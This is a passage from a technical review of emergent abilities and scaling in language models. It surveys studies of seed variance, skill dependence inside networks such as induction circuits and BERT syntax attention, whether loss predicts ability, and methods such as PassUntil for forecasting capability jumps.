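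All-or-nothing results fit the quantization model, but its strict order of learning cannot be right if two networks of the same size, trained on the same data, end up with different skills. Its explanation of the loss would still mostly hold without that order. If chance determines separately whether a run learns each of thousands of skills, runs will learn different skills but almost the same number of them, which would explain why the Qwen models' training loss formed a single group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete for capacity in small models. The number of skills would then vary even less between runs, because a run that misses one skill has more capacity for others, but chance would no longer determine each skill separately.

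In Weaver's terms, the training runs are a case of disorganized complexity, whatever happens inside each model. The runs do not affect one another, so the success rate over hundreds of them is as predictable as the death rate among an insurer's policyholders. A developer who trains only one large model cannot predict its result from that rate, just as a single policyholder cannot predict from the death rate when they will die.

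### Repeated runs of ordinary language models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support from models trained normally on general text. They examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while all ten models did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. The ability also appeared at different points in training, and Baherwani and colleagues trace this variation to when a model learns certain attention patterns. Some failed runs might therefore have succeeded with more training. Each task was simple and consisted of a single prompt.

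Training runs differ less on broad benchmarks. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) also compared ten seeds at each of these sizes, and found that only two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy for their size. Both had sudden spikes in loss during training. But on two of the science benchmarks, runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, so runs with similar scores can have different abilities.

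Results for larger models are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight seeds, even when the order of the training data was the same. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average scores of three 3-billion-parameter models were within half a point of one another. Not every sudden change depends on chance. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, formed at nearly the same point in training with three seeds.

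Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) came close to testing the theory at a realistic size in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, varying only the starting weights. The models' scores differed little on most benchmarks. On MMLU they averaged 25.9%, barely above guessing, so there were no successes to compare with failures. A separate 13-billion-parameter model did jump on MMLU, under both all-or-nothing and continuous scoring, but only after about 800 billion tokens. The ten smaller models may have stopped training too early to jump. Since there was only one larger model, nobody knows whether others like it would have jumped at the same point.

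Cost is the main obstacle to a better test. *SPICE* (2026) used one seed per setting for models of up to 551 million parameters and used its computing budget for tuning instead. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeated runs are uncommon in comparisons of models with a few billion parameters. The largest models cost far more to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released. Training each of them ten times would have cost about $5 billion, as much as OpenAI spent on all its computing for research and development that year.

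## Whether skills depend on one another inside trained models

Repeated training runs can show how often an ability appears, but not which parts of the network it relies on. To find that out, researchers block one part of a network, or supply a part before the network has learned it, and see what happens to the ability. These experiments test Weaver's explanation, which holds only if the parts behind a jump depend on one another.

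### What each view predicts

Suppose an ability draws on two parts of a network. A model with neither part answers 1% of questions correctly, and a model with both answers 61%. If the parts contribute separately, as skills do in the quantization model, a model with only one might score 31%. Blocking one part then removes half the gain, and supplying one early produces half the gain sooner. If the parts depend on each other, as in the organized-complexity view, a model with only one still scores 1%. Blocking one part then removes the whole gain, and supplying one early doesn't raise the score until the other is also present.

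Exact-match scoring can make skills that contribute separately look as if they depend on one another, so a fair test uses a smooth measure, such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If jumps come from chance differences between training runs, a failed run should lack some part that successful runs of the same size have.

Skills can depend on one another in use, when a task needs several skills that a model learned separately, or in learning, when a model cannot learn one skill until it has learned another. Both kinds of dependence can produce a sudden jump in capability, but dependence in learning is harder for forecasters to handle because when one skill appears then depends on when another does.

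### The induction circuit

The best-understood case of mutual dependence is the *induction circuit*, a pair of attention heads that lets a language model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. For example, if a text contains "atten" followed by "tion" and later reaches "atten" again, the circuit helps the model predict "tion". Each head gives weights to earlier words, called its attention pattern, and brings information from the heavily weighted words to the current position.

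1. At the first "tion", a head in an early layer attends to the fragment just before it. This *previous-word head* adds a mark to the model's internal record for "tion", showing that "atten" came before it.
2. At the second "atten", a head in a later layer searches the earlier records for a mark that matches the current fragment, and finds the one on "tion".
3. This *copying head* brings "tion" forward, which raises the probability that the model predicts it next.

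The procedure works even for nonsense strings because it doesn't depend on what the fragments mean. The copying head can't find what followed "atten" last time without the marks made by the previous-word head, and nothing else uses those marks.

Olsson and colleagues showed in 2022, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, that language models form induction heads and that their ability to use earlier text improves sharply when they do. During training, induction heads probably depend on previous-word heads more than the reverse. Training can favor a previous-word head by itself, because the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone. An induction head does little to improve predictions until a previous-word head has marked each word with the one before it.

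### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

In June 2026, Baherwani and colleagues also tried supplying the missing part early. Their repeated Pythia runs had learned the same task at different points in training. The Pythia models come with checkpoints, which are copies saved every 1,000 training steps after the earliest stage. For each run that learned a task, the researchers found the first checkpoint at which the correct next token was the model's most probable one. The correct token's probability stayed very low until just before that checkpoint, then rose sharply. Probability can rise gradually before the correct token ranks first, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the jump.

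They then ran the same prompt through that checkpoint and the one before it. They replaced the earlier model's attention pattern with the later model's, one head at a time, without changing the earlier model's weights, and recorded how much the probability of the right token rose. Copying the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together recovered most of the later model's performance. The earlier model already had most of what the task required and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

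Between the two checkpoints, two heads changed how they processed the repeated sequence of numbers. One stopped spreading its attention almost evenly and attended to the previous token instead, while the other began attending to the token it needed to copy. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the task requires both. In a different task, where the right answer was "Mary", a head that had given much of its weight to "John" moved most of it to "Mary". Copying more heads raised the probability further, so no single head accounted for the ability.

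This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck, but weaker evidence that the heads depend on each other. Even if each head contributed separately, the effects would add up as the researchers copied more heads. Distinguishing the two cases would require comparing the effect of copying several heads together with the sum of their individual effects. The method also bypasses part of the dependence, because a copied pattern already points to the right token, so a copying head that receives one no longer needs the previous-word head to find it. The method also can't help a run that never learns the task, because such a run has no later checkpoint to copy from.

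Different prompts for the same task also began to work at different times within one run. The most effective heads for different repetition prompts overlapped by 23% on average in the 410-million-parameter models, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that a model learns the procedure and when to apply it separately. A benchmark that averages over many prompts would then show a more gradual rise than any single prompt.

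The researchers had more control in an artificial task, in which a small network saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit was the parity of three particular earlier bits. The total loss fell in sudden drops. In the drop they examined closely, two attention heads together learned which three bits determined one output bit. When the researchers pushed the heads toward the right bits from the start, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version, where each output bit depended on eight earlier bits, a network without this help made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, while one with it finished learning in under 1,000.

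Both views describe part of this result. The three bits that determine an output are useless separately, but networks with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders, so no fixed chain of prerequisites connected the outputs. Small connected groups like these would allow smooth losses and sudden jumps together. A defender of the quantization model can still claim that skills are independent by counting each output bit, or the whole induction circuit, as one skill. The dispute is then about how large the connected groups are and whether the groups also depend on one another.

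### Suppressing attention to syntax

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and blocked a part of the model while it was still learning. Some of BERT's attention heads learn to track syntax, for instance by linking a verb to its object. In all three runs without blocking, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly at the start of a steep drop in the loss. Soon afterward, scores began to climb on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, where guessing earns 50%.

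The researchers added a term to the training loss that penalized or rewarded attention between syntactically related words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

| Syntax-tracking attention | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

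Suppression removed the sudden rise in grammar scores, which supports the idea that grammatical ability normally depends on this attention. But the suppressed models still scored 17 points above guessing, compared with 24 for the normal ones. Chen and colleagues call the attention necessary for handling complex grammar, but accept that models eventually develop other ways to represent some of it. The penalty may also have disrupted attention that served other purposes, so some of the damage may not be due to lost syntax. Promoting the attention improved the loss early in training but made it much worse later, and grammar scores ended up no higher than normal.

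Skills can support each other, but they can also compete for the same network, which neither view predicts. Models whose syntax-tracking attention was suppressed improved earlier than normal ones, at around 6,000 steps, apparently by using a different strategy that this attention usually crowds out. Brief suppression made models slightly better for a while, and long suppression prevented the usual burst of syntax-tracking attention. A forecaster who knows only which skills require which others would miss this competition.

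### Interaction inside a model and correlation between models

Chen and colleagues compared training runs with different seeds and found no correlation between how closely a model's attention tracked syntax and how capable the model was. Yet suppressing that attention harmed the model. Both results can be true if every normal run develops enough syntax-tracking attention that having more makes no difference.

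Skills don't necessarily interact just because their test scores rise together. Suppose three models of increasing size score 20%, 50% and 80% on arithmetic, and get the same scores on French. The scores correlate perfectly, but that may only be because larger models are better at both. Disabling everything the largest model uses for arithmetic might leave its French intact.

Comparing models that differ only in seed rules out size as the explanation for correlated skills, but not other shared causes, such as a sudden spike in the loss during one run that could damage many unrelated skills at once. We cannot infer from correlation whether blocking one skill would disable another, and only an intervention inside a model can test that directly.

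### Concepts learned separately and used together

A jump can occur even when a model can learn each component skill without the others. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained image generators to draw circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training images covered four of the eight combinations. Of the other four, the small blue triangle was the hardest to draw because it differed from every training combination in at least two properties.

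The generators learned the training combinations first, then new ones that differed in a single property, and finally the small blue triangle, which appeared suddenly around the 40th pass through the training data. The triangle's accuracy score was the product of the probabilities that its shape, color and size were right. The generators learned color more slowly than the other two, which kept the product low. When the researchers added the probabilities instead of multiplying them, progress looked smooth. The product is the *p*^*k* formula again, with concepts in place of tokens, but here multiplying fits the task, because a red triangle fails a request for a blue one.

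Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a simple model in which a network has a fixed chance *p* of learning each concept at every step, independently of the others, and never forgets one. After *t* steps, the probability that it has all *n* concepts is

$$P = \left[1-(1-p)^t\right]^n.$$

If *p* is 5%, a single concept has an even chance of being in place after about 14 steps, and all ten concepts after about 53. Reaching a 90% probability takes 22 times as many steps as reaching 10% for one concept, but only 2.9 times as many for all ten. The rise from 10% to 90% still takes more steps with ten concepts, about 58 instead of 43. The jump looks steep because it starts late and because plots of scale usually have a logarithmic axis.

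On this account, a task requires several concepts together, but learning one concept does not affect whether or when the network learns another. If this account is right, a forecaster who tracks each concept separately can predict when the network will be able to combine them. The experiment does not establish that independence, because the researchers never blocked one concept to see whether the network still learned the others at the usual time.

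Whether a model can separate concepts also depends on its training data. When trained on a different set of four combinations that did not vary the properties one at a time, the generator drew small triangles when it should have drawn circles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this and sometimes overwrote what the generator had already learned. In a trial with celebrity photographs that varied in gender, hair color and smiling, the order of learning only partly matched the pattern from the geometric shapes.

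### Percolation in an artificial language

Lubana was also first author, with Kawaguchi and colleagues, of *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), a study in which learning happened in stages. The study used an invented language with a grammar, 900 things to talk about and 18,000 properties. The things and properties fall into ten classes, and a sentence makes sense only if it combines a thing with properties from its own class. For example, a man can walk but a telephone cannot.

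The network produced grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, when its grammar first reached its best level, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Shortly afterward it got much better at two narrower tasks, unscrambling sentences and building sentences from given words. Much later, it began to learn which descriptions suit which things.

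When Lubana and colleagues added more descriptive properties, the network took longer to learn descriptions and to become able to unscramble descriptive sentences. Its grammar, its grasp of which verbs fit which subjects, and its ability to unscramble sentences without descriptions were practically unaffected. This selective delay is evidence that unscrambling descriptive sentences depends on learning descriptions. It is stronger evidence than the order of the stages, since one skill can follow another without requiring it.

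One explanation for the late stage treats each pairing in the training text as a line between a thing and a property. A network trained on sentences in which a man walks, a lawyer walks and a man is stoic can infer that a lawyer may be stoic too. Such inferences become possible on a large scale once the lines join most of the things and properties in a class into one cluster, as in a random network of skills. With *E* things and *K* properties, the threshold is about √(*EK*) pairings. For a class with 90 things and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairings.

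The theory predicts that the point at which the network starts to generalize moves in proportion to √*K*, where *K* is the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double the training needed. The results for descriptions matched this. For unscrambling descriptive sentences, however, the delay grew as *K* to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties would require eight times as much training. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this difference. The theory predicts how the threshold shifts with *K*, but not the training step at which it occurs.

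The experiment's language also suits the theory. Everything in a class goes together, so a chain of inferences leads to a true conclusion however long it is. In English, by contrast, reasoning from robins to penguins leads to the false conclusion that penguins fly. Nayak and Varshney's model of linked skills also needs long chains to work, and this experiment shows that a network can use them only where the data make them reliable.

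### Predicting the steps from hierarchical data

Learning can be predictable even when skills depend on one another. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) calculate how much data a network needs to learn each level of an artificial language. In these languages, a hidden symbol at the top produces a group of symbols below it, each of those produces another group, and so on down to the visible words. The network can learn a level's rules once the correlations they create between groups of words and the word to be predicted stand out from chance. With *P* training examples, chance correlations shrink as 1/√*P*, while the real ones get weaker with each level.

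If every hidden symbol can produce *m* different groups, each further level requires *m*² times as much data. In one of their experiments *m* was 8, so each level needed 64 times as much. Each level also cut the remaining excess loss to roughly a quarter, so the excess loss was roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the amount of data. The steps therefore follow a power law, even though a network uses the lower levels to work out the higher ones. Minniti and colleagues also found a power law for skills with prerequisites.

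They then made some rules far more common than others, as the quantization model assumes for skills. When the task was to classify whole sequences, these frequencies set the exponent of the power law, which followed the quantization model's formula, *a*/(*a*+1). For next-word prediction, the exponent depended on the hierarchy instead, and the frequencies changed only the details of the curve. So even if skills in real text have the frequencies that Michaud and colleagues assume, those frequencies may not determine the scaling law.

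Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, extended the idea to ordinary text. They measured how quickly the correlation between two words fades with the distance *n* between them, roughly as *n*^−β, and how quickly uncertainty about the next word falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text, roughly as *n*^−γ. A correlation stands out from chance only if *n*^−β is larger than about 1/√*P*, where *P* is now the number of training tokens. A model can therefore use words up to a distance of about *P*^(1/(2β)), which gives

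$$L - E \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

For a collection of simple stories, β was 0.88 and γ was 0.325, so the predicted exponent was 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the loss of networks trained on those texts, without any constants fitted to the scaling curves. The theory also implies that a network can use information at a given distance only after the amount of training data passes a threshold for that distance. For the stories, doubling the distance takes about 3.4 times as much text.

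These exponents describe how words depend on each other, and a forecaster can measure β by counting pairs of words. β is an average over connections, which is what the narrower version of Weaver's claim requires. γ is harder to estimate because Cagnetta and colleagues get it from the losses of trained networks, though different network designs gave consistent values. Their experiments covered distances of only a few tens of tokens. A power law in the loss also doesn't prove that the data are hierarchical. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports scaling laws for networks that learned to predict random walks on graphs, even when the correlations in the data followed no power law.

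The newest study in this line of work, Parley's (2026) *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, used an ambiguous language in which each symbol can split into either two or three parts, so a network must also work out how a sentence divides. The network's loss on the last word fell in steps, and the measured plateaus matched the levels Parley calculated from theory. At first the network uses only the two preceding words and cannot tell whether they and the last word form a group of three, and the predicted loss is about 1.21. Once it can recognize groups of three, the predicted loss is 0.69.

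For each later stage, Parley found that a particular hidden symbol had become readable from the network's internal activity. This is consistent with the network needing the symbol to progress, but Parley did not test that by blocking any symbol. The calculation also gives the size of each step but not the amount of data at which the step occurs.

### How far the evidence reaches

The largest model in any of these interventions had 410 million parameters. The GPT-3 model that scored 8% on three-digit addition was about 30 times larger, and the one that scored 80% was over 400 times larger. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Their tasks may be unusually favorable, since researchers already understood several of the mechanisms involved.

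Copying attention patterns is feasible for a large model because it requires only one training run with saved checkpoints, whereas measuring a success rate requires many runs. But it works only between checkpoints of the same model, because the heads of a small model do not correspond to those of a large one. It can therefore explain a jump during training but not, by itself, a jump between sizes. For a jump during training to show up as a jump between sizes, larger models must learn the tasks earlier, as larger Pythia models did on average.

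Blocking experiments may be harder to interpret in large models, which have more attention heads that could take over from a missing one. If a large model kept an ability after researchers disabled one part, the ability might never have depended on that part, or another part might have taken over. BERT's partial recovery without its usual syntax-tracking attention suggests that the second explanation is a real possibility.

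A model almost certainly needs both column addition and carrying to add multi-digit numbers reliably, because one that adds each column correctly but never carries will get many sums wrong. Nobody has shown whether GPT-3 had to learn column addition before it could learn to carry, or learned the two skills separately and succeeded at addition once it had both.

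## Whether average loss determines what a model can do

Researchers can block or copy attention heads only in a model that exists. A developer planning a larger one has to work from a forecast of its loss. To predict its abilities from that forecast, the developer must assume that models with the same loss have roughly the same abilities, and that the curve relating loss to ability continues in a known way beyond the models already trained. Researchers now have good evidence that models with equal loss usually have similar abilities, within limits, but predictions made by extending the curve often fail.

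### A threshold at the same loss for every size

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. On each benchmark, the points from all three models fell on one curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly if their losses matched.

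On eight of the benchmarks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, models of every size did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of school math problems in English and in Chinese translation. They are two kinds of test, each in two languages, so the shared threshold is less striking than it would be across four unrelated tests.

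Softer scoring did not remove the threshold on the two exams. Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer, which also began to improve only at the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this did not reflect knowledge. On four-option questions, a model that always answers A with complete confidence gets a Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), and one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score without understanding the questions, and the models beat 0.75 only after the threshold. Du and colleagues did not test softer scoring on the math problems, which they marked by exact match, so harsh scoring may explain part of the flat stretch there.

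### Why loss tracks abilities it barely measures

Learning to add hardly changes a model's average loss, so it is surprising that the loss predicts whether the model can add. The most likely explanation is that models trained on the same text learn roughly the same things in roughly the same order, as the quantization model assumes. Two such models with the same loss would then have roughly the same abilities, even though the loss doesn't measure those abilities directly. The same inference would not work for models trained on different text.

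In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to compare models' loss on general text with their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two losses followed a smooth curve for models trained on the same text, and changing that text produced a different curve. Changing the type of network had little effect on the curve, and changing the network's size or the training settings had practically none.

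Four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters, illustrate this after they had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a standard language-model design, while Mamba has no attention heads. C4 is a general collection of web pages, and FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational ones.

| Model | Training text | Average loss on five collections of general text | Average loss on correct test answers |
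|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but the one trained on C4 is much worse at predicting the test answers. On MMLU alone, its loss is 5.33, compared with 2.24 for the other model. Replacing Llama with Mamba while keeping the same training text changes the test loss by at most 0.16.

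Loss on the right answer doesn't determine accuracy, because a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. One of the Mamba models never beat guessing on the ARC Challenge science questions, yet the curve fitted its losses there as well as anywhere. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied accuracy directly in *Small-Scale Experiments*. On each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, models of different sizes and randomly chosen designs again fell along a single curve, provided they were trained on the same text. Some curves were noisy, and some both rose and fell. The models had at most 268 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about harder abilities.

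Even when loss is measured on a fixed text, it only approximately matches what a model can do. Zhao and colleagues' 80 retrained Qwen models had similar losses, but their MMLU scores fell into separate groups. Patel and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models with identical loss differed substantially on other tasks. Du and colleagues reply that several findings of this kind concern models with further training on a particular task, or models whose loss was already near its minimum, unlike most large language models. It is probably safest to say that loss determines how likely a model is to have an ability, and that whether a particular model has it depends on chance.

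### A reliable curve that gives no warning

Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens. On all twelve benchmarks, models with the same loss again had about the same score. But on the four benchmarks with a threshold, all 28 scored close to chance, so a researcher who had only these models could not have told at what loss scores start to rise.

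Like average loss, temperature is an average, taken over the motions of many molecules. At ordinary pressure it determines whether water is liquid or frozen, but a record of water staying liquid at 30, 20 and 10 degrees Celsius gives no indication that it will freeze at 0.

Du and colleagues write this as a formula. If *L* is the loss and η is the threshold, then

$$\text{score above chance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

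where *f* rises as the loss falls. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss is a floor *F* plus *A*/*N*^α, so a threshold in loss is also a threshold in size:

$$N > \left(\frac{A}{\eta - F}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose a model's loss is 0.8 above the floor, the threshold η is 0.5 above it, and α is 0.34. The developer then needs a model about four times larger to reach the threshold. A developer who doesn't know η can still get a good estimate of the larger model's loss from the scaling law, but can't tell whether that loss is low enough. Developers can't look η up either, because the figure of 2.2 applies only to models with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same training text.

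### Forty-six benchmarks

A flat stretch is only one of the shapes that make a curve hard to extend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier project's results on 46 benchmarks and asked how many followed a simple curve such as

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where *x* is the loss on a held-out text and *y* is the score. Only 18 did, or 39%. On some of the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, or changed direction partway. Others were too erratic to be useful or had no trend at all. A last group stayed low and then rose steeply, which is the pattern of a capability jump.

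Loss does match ability in some of the remaining 61%. Models trained on the same text can all follow a curve that goes down and then up, and that curve will mislead anyone who has seen only the first half. The 39% also comes from one project's models and benchmarks, and Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the trend on a single benchmark can depend on how researchers set up the comparison.

To compare models trained on different texts, researchers have to measure loss on a common text, and their choice of text can reverse the result. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection, using a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to score higher at the same loss when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to score higher when they measured it on code in 100 programming languages,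 even though the test scores hadn't changed. RedPajama contains more code, so models trained on it presumably predict code better, which makes their test scores look low for their loss.

Details of the test matter too. Two projects trained models on some of the same texts and tested them on the same set of common-sense questions. Scores improved steadily in one project but changed direction in the other, and the projects had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's scores had no visible trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The other project's models covered a wider range, and their scores did show a trend.

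Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) had more success in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predicted scores directly from computing power, without using loss, and kept the mixture of training text and the ratio of text to parameters fixed. Curves fitted to smaller runs predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the computing power, with an average error of two percentage points across twelve benchmarks. But they fitted the curves only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so they were forecasting abilities that had already begun to improve. Under the same rule, a forecaster trying to predict the largest GPT-3 model's addition score could have used only the 13-billion-parameter model's score, which is not enough to determine a curve.

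### What small runs do predict

Researchers can predict loss even from tiny models if they tune them thoroughly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the usual scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. The law was accurate when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but they could not fit a usable one with only 4 or 16. Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

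Small runs can also show which of two designs is better. Researchers once took nearly three years to settle where in a language model to put the normalization layers, which keep its internal signals at a steady scale. Lourie, Cho and colleagues reached the accepted answer with models of at most 134 million parameters, using as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. (If the training text grows in proportion to the model, one billion-parameter run takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters.) Researchers can make this kind of comparison without knowing which abilities appear at which loss. If equal loss means equal ability, a design that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches every ability with less compute, including abilities nobody has foreseen.

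The forecasts get worse over longer distances. When the researchers fitted scaling laws to separate samples of small runs, the laws agreed near the data and spread apart beyond it, mainly because each had a different estimate of the floor. Take two invented laws,

$$L = 1.0 + 2.0\,x^{-0.2} \quad\text{and}\quad L = 1.5 + 1.5\,x^{-0.29},$$

where *x* is a model's size relative to the smallest one trained. Up to *x* = 8, they differ by less than 0.02. At *x* = 1,000, they give losses of 1.50 and 1.70. If an ability begins at a loss of 1.6, one law implies that the larger model will have it and the other implies that it will not. A forecaster can therefore get an ability wrong even when the threshold is known.

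### GPT-4's coding score and Hindsight Neglect

The best-known forecasts of this kind are in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this law to accurately predict the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data.

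OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, using models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. If *p* is the success rate on a problem and *C* is computing power, the average over problems approximately followed

$$-\,\overline{\ln p} = b\,C^{-k},$$

where *b* and *k* are positive constants. If *k* were 0.15, for example, a thousandfold increase in computing power would raise the success rate on a typical problem from 1% to about 20%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It published the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate, and reported that the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

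OpenAI cited Hindsight Neglect as an ability that was still hard to predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that in this test, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. In the worked examples in the prompt, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The model then has to judge a bet whose outcome doesn't match its odds. Suppose someone had a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of losing $5, and lost. The right answer is yes, because the bet was worth $8.50 on average, but a model that judges by the outcome answers no.

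GPT-4 did much better on this test, although earlier models had done worse as they grew and extending that trend would have predicted a further decline. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already described similar reversals.

The coding forecast was easier because it started after the ability had appeared. The fit used the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined at zero, so it could include only problems that every small model had solved at least once in many attempts. GPT-4 then did reliably what the smaller models had done occasionally. In Hindsight Neglect, the worked examples fit two rules, one based on the odds and one on the outcome, and the score depends on which rule a model applies. Perhaps models first got better at picking up the simpler rule from the examples, and only later at working out the odds. If so, the falling scores measured progress with the wrong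 rule and could not have shown when a model would switch to the right one.

OpenAI's success is therefore good evidence that forecasters can extend a curve that has begun to rise, even over a thousandfold increase in computing power, but weak evidence about whether they can predict jumps. The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, where a jump was most likely.

### Averaging, changed data and extrapolation

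Nobody has measured how much each of these problems contributes to failed forecasts in general, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough figure for averaging. The researchers observed the first fifth of a training run and predicted its scores on 66 benchmarks for the rest. The usual method, an S-shaped curve from average loss to score, was off by 3.56 percentage points on average, even though the researchers supplied it with the true later losses. A small neural network trained on thousands of earlier score histories reduced the error to 1.99 points.

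About 90% of that improvement came from replacing the fixed curve with a network given only past scores. The other 10% came from also giving the network the separate losses on 256,000 pieces of text. Giving it average losses instead did not help. Averaging therefore discarded some useful information, but using the wrong shape of curve caused far more error. The split may be different for sudden jumps, because the network was trained on runs in which scores on such benchmarks were already changing, and an ability that no model has yet shown has no history of changing scores.

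In the Llama example, changing the training text moved the loss on test answers by 0.74, while the average loss on general text stayed the same. So when a developer compares models trained on different texts, or changes the text from one generation to the next, a scaling law fitted to one set of texts can correctly predict the average loss of a model trained on another and still mislead the developer about that model's abilities.

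Among models trained on the same text, average loss largely determines what a model can do. This counts against the simplest use of Weaver's distinction, in which an average over separate predictions cannot determine a model's capabilities. Forecasts of jumps still fail, mainly because no one knows how capability changes at losses lower than those already reached. This is a gap in theory more than in data. Researchers have built several methods to find the threshold for a jump from models that have not yet reached it.

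## Whether a jump can be forecast before it happens

Before a jump, a model scores zero on the task or no better than guessing, and its average loss doesn't show how close the jump is. To forecast the jump, researchers have to measure something else. Some count very rare successes or give small models extra training on the task. Others split the average loss into parts or look for a change inside the network.

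One way to compare these methods is to divide the computing power used to train the model that has the ability by that used to train the most heavily trained model in the forecast's data. For GPT-4's coding score, this ratio was at least 1,000, but the small models could already solve some of the problems. For abilities that smaller models seem to lack, the highest ratio so far is about four.

### Counting rare successes

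A model that scores zero on a small test may still succeed on rare occasions. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which keeps sampling answers to a problem until one or two are right. It estimates the success rate by dividing the number of right answers by the number of attempts. The researchers stopped after 100,000 attempts, so the method can detect success rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

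If the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law toward zero, all at the same rate, the success rate *p* of a model with *N* parameters is

$$p = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}, \quad\text{so}\quad \ln(-\ln p) = \ln c - \alpha \ln N.$$

This is essentially the curve OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding score. The second form is a straight line, which a forecaster can fit to small models and extend to larger ones. For example, if doubling a model's size raises its success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the next five doublings should give about 0.6%, 2%, 5%, 11% and 19%. The line is straight throughout, although on an ordinary test the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

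Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the models with up to 1.5 billion to forecast the success rate of the largest. They fitted one line to the average over all problems, then a separate line to each problem, because success rates on easy problems level off while those on hard ones are still near zero. When small models had too few successes on a problem, the researchers estimated the success rate from the loss on the correct answer.

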